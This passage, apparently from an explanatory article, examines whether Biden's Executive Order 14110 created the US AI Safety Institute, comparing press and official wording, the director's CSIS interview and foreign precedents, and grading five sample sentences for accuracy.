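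Two other Bloomberg articles used more careful wording, and both were accurate on this point. A month before the revocation, Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) reported that Biden had asked NIST to monitor AI and test its safety, and that NIST "has since launched" an institute. Less than a day after the "prompted" article, Bloomberg Law wrote that the institute was created "on the heels of" the order.

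Some writers described the institute's origin correctly by naming the agency. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* describes it as "created within" NIST. Others correctly named the administration as a whole. The House Science Committee (2026), in its briefing paper for a January hearing, described the institute as created "by the Biden Administration in 2023", and the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, described it as "created during the Biden Administration".

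In *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, Frazier (2025) placed the institute's founding "in the wake of" the order, which is also accurate. But according to the subheading, Trump's move "reverses the Biden administration's creation of infrastructure for testing frontier AI models". A reader who stopped there could have concluded that the institute was gone.

The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does not mention the order in its account of the institute's founding. In a passage on international activities, it states that the United States established the institute "in tandem with the summit" at Bletchley Park to put NIST's risk framework into practice. This is accurate, but it arguably separates the order and the institute too sharply, because Commerce always gave the order's tasks as one of the institute's purposes.

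ARI went further than the others and corrected the mistake outright. Its explainer also covers a project that the order did mandate, the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and data. Unlike the institute, the pilot lost what ARI called its "incepting document" when the order was repealed, though ARI expected existing projects to continue.

### Why people connect the two

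ARI said many people connect the institute to the order because the institute was announced "a day after" it. The gap was two days, so even ARI's correction placed the events too close together. ARI offered no evidence about what people had read or thought, so its explanation is an inference. It is very plausible, though, because the order was the biggest AI news in Washington that week and any report on the institute was likely to mention it.

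There is better evidence that official phrasing contributed. The Department of Commerce's release put Biden's direction in its headline and the order in its first paragraph. A writer condensing the release could turn "will support the responsibilities assigned" under the order into a responsibility under the order by dropping a few words. Akin Gump seems to have done this in a notice within hours, though this is an inference because the notice doesn't cite the release.

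The Department of Commerce encouraged the same reading on the order's first anniversary, when it published a statement about its progress in implementing "significant pieces" of the order. In that statement, Raimondo listed "building a national AI safety institute" among the department's achievements. The White House (2024) marked the anniversary by announcing that agencies had completed on schedule all of the more than one hundred actions the order had set for the year. Someone who saw both statements could easily have assumed that creating the institute was one of those actions.

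According to NIST's own summary, *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, the order directed the agency to write guidelines and reports on generative AI, secure software, synthetic content and global standards, and to make testing environments available. The summary does not list creating an institute. But NIST created that web page on 21 January 2025, the day after the order was revoked, so people writing in 2023 or 2024 could not have consulted it.

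In her anniversary statement, Raimondo recalled that Biden had "instructed me and leaders across the Administration to pull every lever" to keep up with AI. An instruction that broad would have left her to decide whether to open an institute, but she may have been paraphrasing the order.

Similar names may have added to the confusion. Biden's order called for an AI Safety and Security Board, an AI safety programme in healthcare and at least four more National AI Research Institutes. A reader who half remembered "AI safety" and "institutes" could have combined them. This is a guess, as no one is known to have reported making that mistake.

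The memorandum of October 2024 is another possible source of the confusion, because it did name the institute and most people would not distinguish a presidential memorandum from an executive order. It can't explain the mistake at NOTUS, because NOTUS dated the order to the previous year.

### Elizabeth Kelly's "origin story"

Kelly worked on the order and then led the institute. When she became director in February 2024, White House deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed called her a "driving force" behind the order (The Washington Times, 2024). She described herself in nearly the same words that July, in an interview with Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The transcript, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (CSIS, 2024), shows how an informed conversation can wrongly suggest that the order created the institute, even when no one says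 anything false about the institute's legal origin.

Allen asked whether the institute concentrated on the most advanced AI. Kelly said it did, partly because of its "origin story", which she connected with the president's executive order. She divided the order into three parts. One encouraged innovation, and another dealt with uses of AI, such as lending decisions, that existing regulators could already police. The third dealt with the frontier models behind the new products, and she said the institute focused on those.

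The director was explaining the institute's focus, and the order is a reasonable explanation for it. But "origin story" is memorable, and a listener could easily take it for legal history because she used it in the same sentence as "executive order".

Later Allen asked, "what did the executive order direct the AI Safety Institute to do?" Strictly, the order gave the institute no instructions, since Biden had addressed them to the Secretary of Commerce and NIST. Kelly didn't correct the premise. She listed guidance released the previous Friday, including documents on secure software and generative AI and a plan for global standards, all of which the order had asked the department or NIST to produce. She used "we" for both the institute and NIST, its parent agency. At one point she began a sentence about a report with "So we", broke off, and continued with "NIST released".

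She had little reason to interrupt him, because the institute was helping to do the order's work and she could discuss that work without explaining which bodies the order named. By the end, Allen was telling her that the order had assigned her "a lot of homework". He had also expected her institute to be in charge of the order's reporting requirement for companies, until she explained that another Commerce bureau was running it. Allen specialised in AI policy, and if he could make these assumptions, a general reporter on a deadline could too.

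### Would the institute exist without the order?

The best defence of the claim is that the institute might not have existed without the order. The department cited the order's tasks to justify the new office, and the first director came from the team that wrote the order. On this view, "created" is harmless shorthand for "brought about".

The order clearly mattered, but it was not the only influence on the institute. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that people usually credit Britain with the idea. The British government announced a taskforce on advanced models in April 2023 and later turned it into its own institute. The paper describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as all "heavily influenced" by the British process that led to the Bletchley Park summit. This is a passing judgement, since the paper did not set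 out to explain why the institutes emerged, but it fits the timing.

Japan established an AI safety institute in February 2024. Executive Order 14110 did not apply there, so Japan's example shows that a government could create such an institute without that order. The comparison is imperfect, because by then Japan could copy the American and British institutes.

The reference list in Araujo and colleagues' paper dates NIST's web page for the institute to 26 October 2023, four days before Biden signed the order and the same day Sunak announced the British institute. If the date is right, NIST was preparing for an institute before the order was signed. This is weak evidence, because a website may date a page from its first draft, and staff who knew the order was coming could have been preparing for it.

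The companies' promises were another reason for an institute. In July 2023, leading AI developers made voluntary commitments to the White House. Allen recalled wondering at the time who in the government was qualified to test what the companies were doing. When Kelly described her plans to test new models before release, she attributed the companies' cooperation to those commitments and to others made through the G7, the group of large advanced economies, and didn't mention the order. She also said the institute would look at models too small to fall under the order's reporting requirement, because smaller models were becoming more capable too. Much of the case for testing, which was central to the institute's work, did not depend on the order.

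The order probably influenced when the institute opened, what it did first and who ran it. Nobody can know whether the institute would have existed without the order. Given the British plan and the companies' commitments, it seems more likely than not that the US would still have created an institute, though perhaps a later or smaller one.

Even if the defence of the claim succeeded completely, it would justify saying only that the order "prompted" the institute. The institute might not have existed without the Bletchley summit either, yet writers don't credit Rishi Sunak, who hosted the summit, with creating it.

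### Five sentences, graded

Small changes in wording make a large difference to whether a sentence about the institute is true.

| Sentence | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Executive Order 14110 created the US AI Safety Institute." | False | Biden did not establish the institute in the order or tell anyone else to. |
| "Raimondo created the institute under the order." | Wrong in the usual sense | "Under" implies that the order gave her the power. She already had it. |
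| "The order prompted the creation of the institute." | Loose | The order was one cause among several, and the administration probably planned the two together. |
| "The Biden administration announced the institute two days after Biden signed the order." | Accurate but incomplete | The facts are right, but readers don't learn who set up the institute and may assume the order did. |
| "The Commerce Department set up the institute at NIST, partly to carry out tasks in the order." | Accurate | It credits the department and gives the order its proper role. "Partly" allows for the institute's other purposes. |

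"Under the order" is the hardest phrase to grade. To a lawyer, an official acts under a law or an order when it gives her the power to act. In everyday English, the phrase can mean little more than "as part of the work the order began", which is nearly true of the institute. The phrase is best avoided because the readers most likely to care about the difference are also the most likely to read it in the legal sense. A writer who wants to credit Biden personally can add "at President Biden's direction" to the last sentence in the table, since the department described his role that way.
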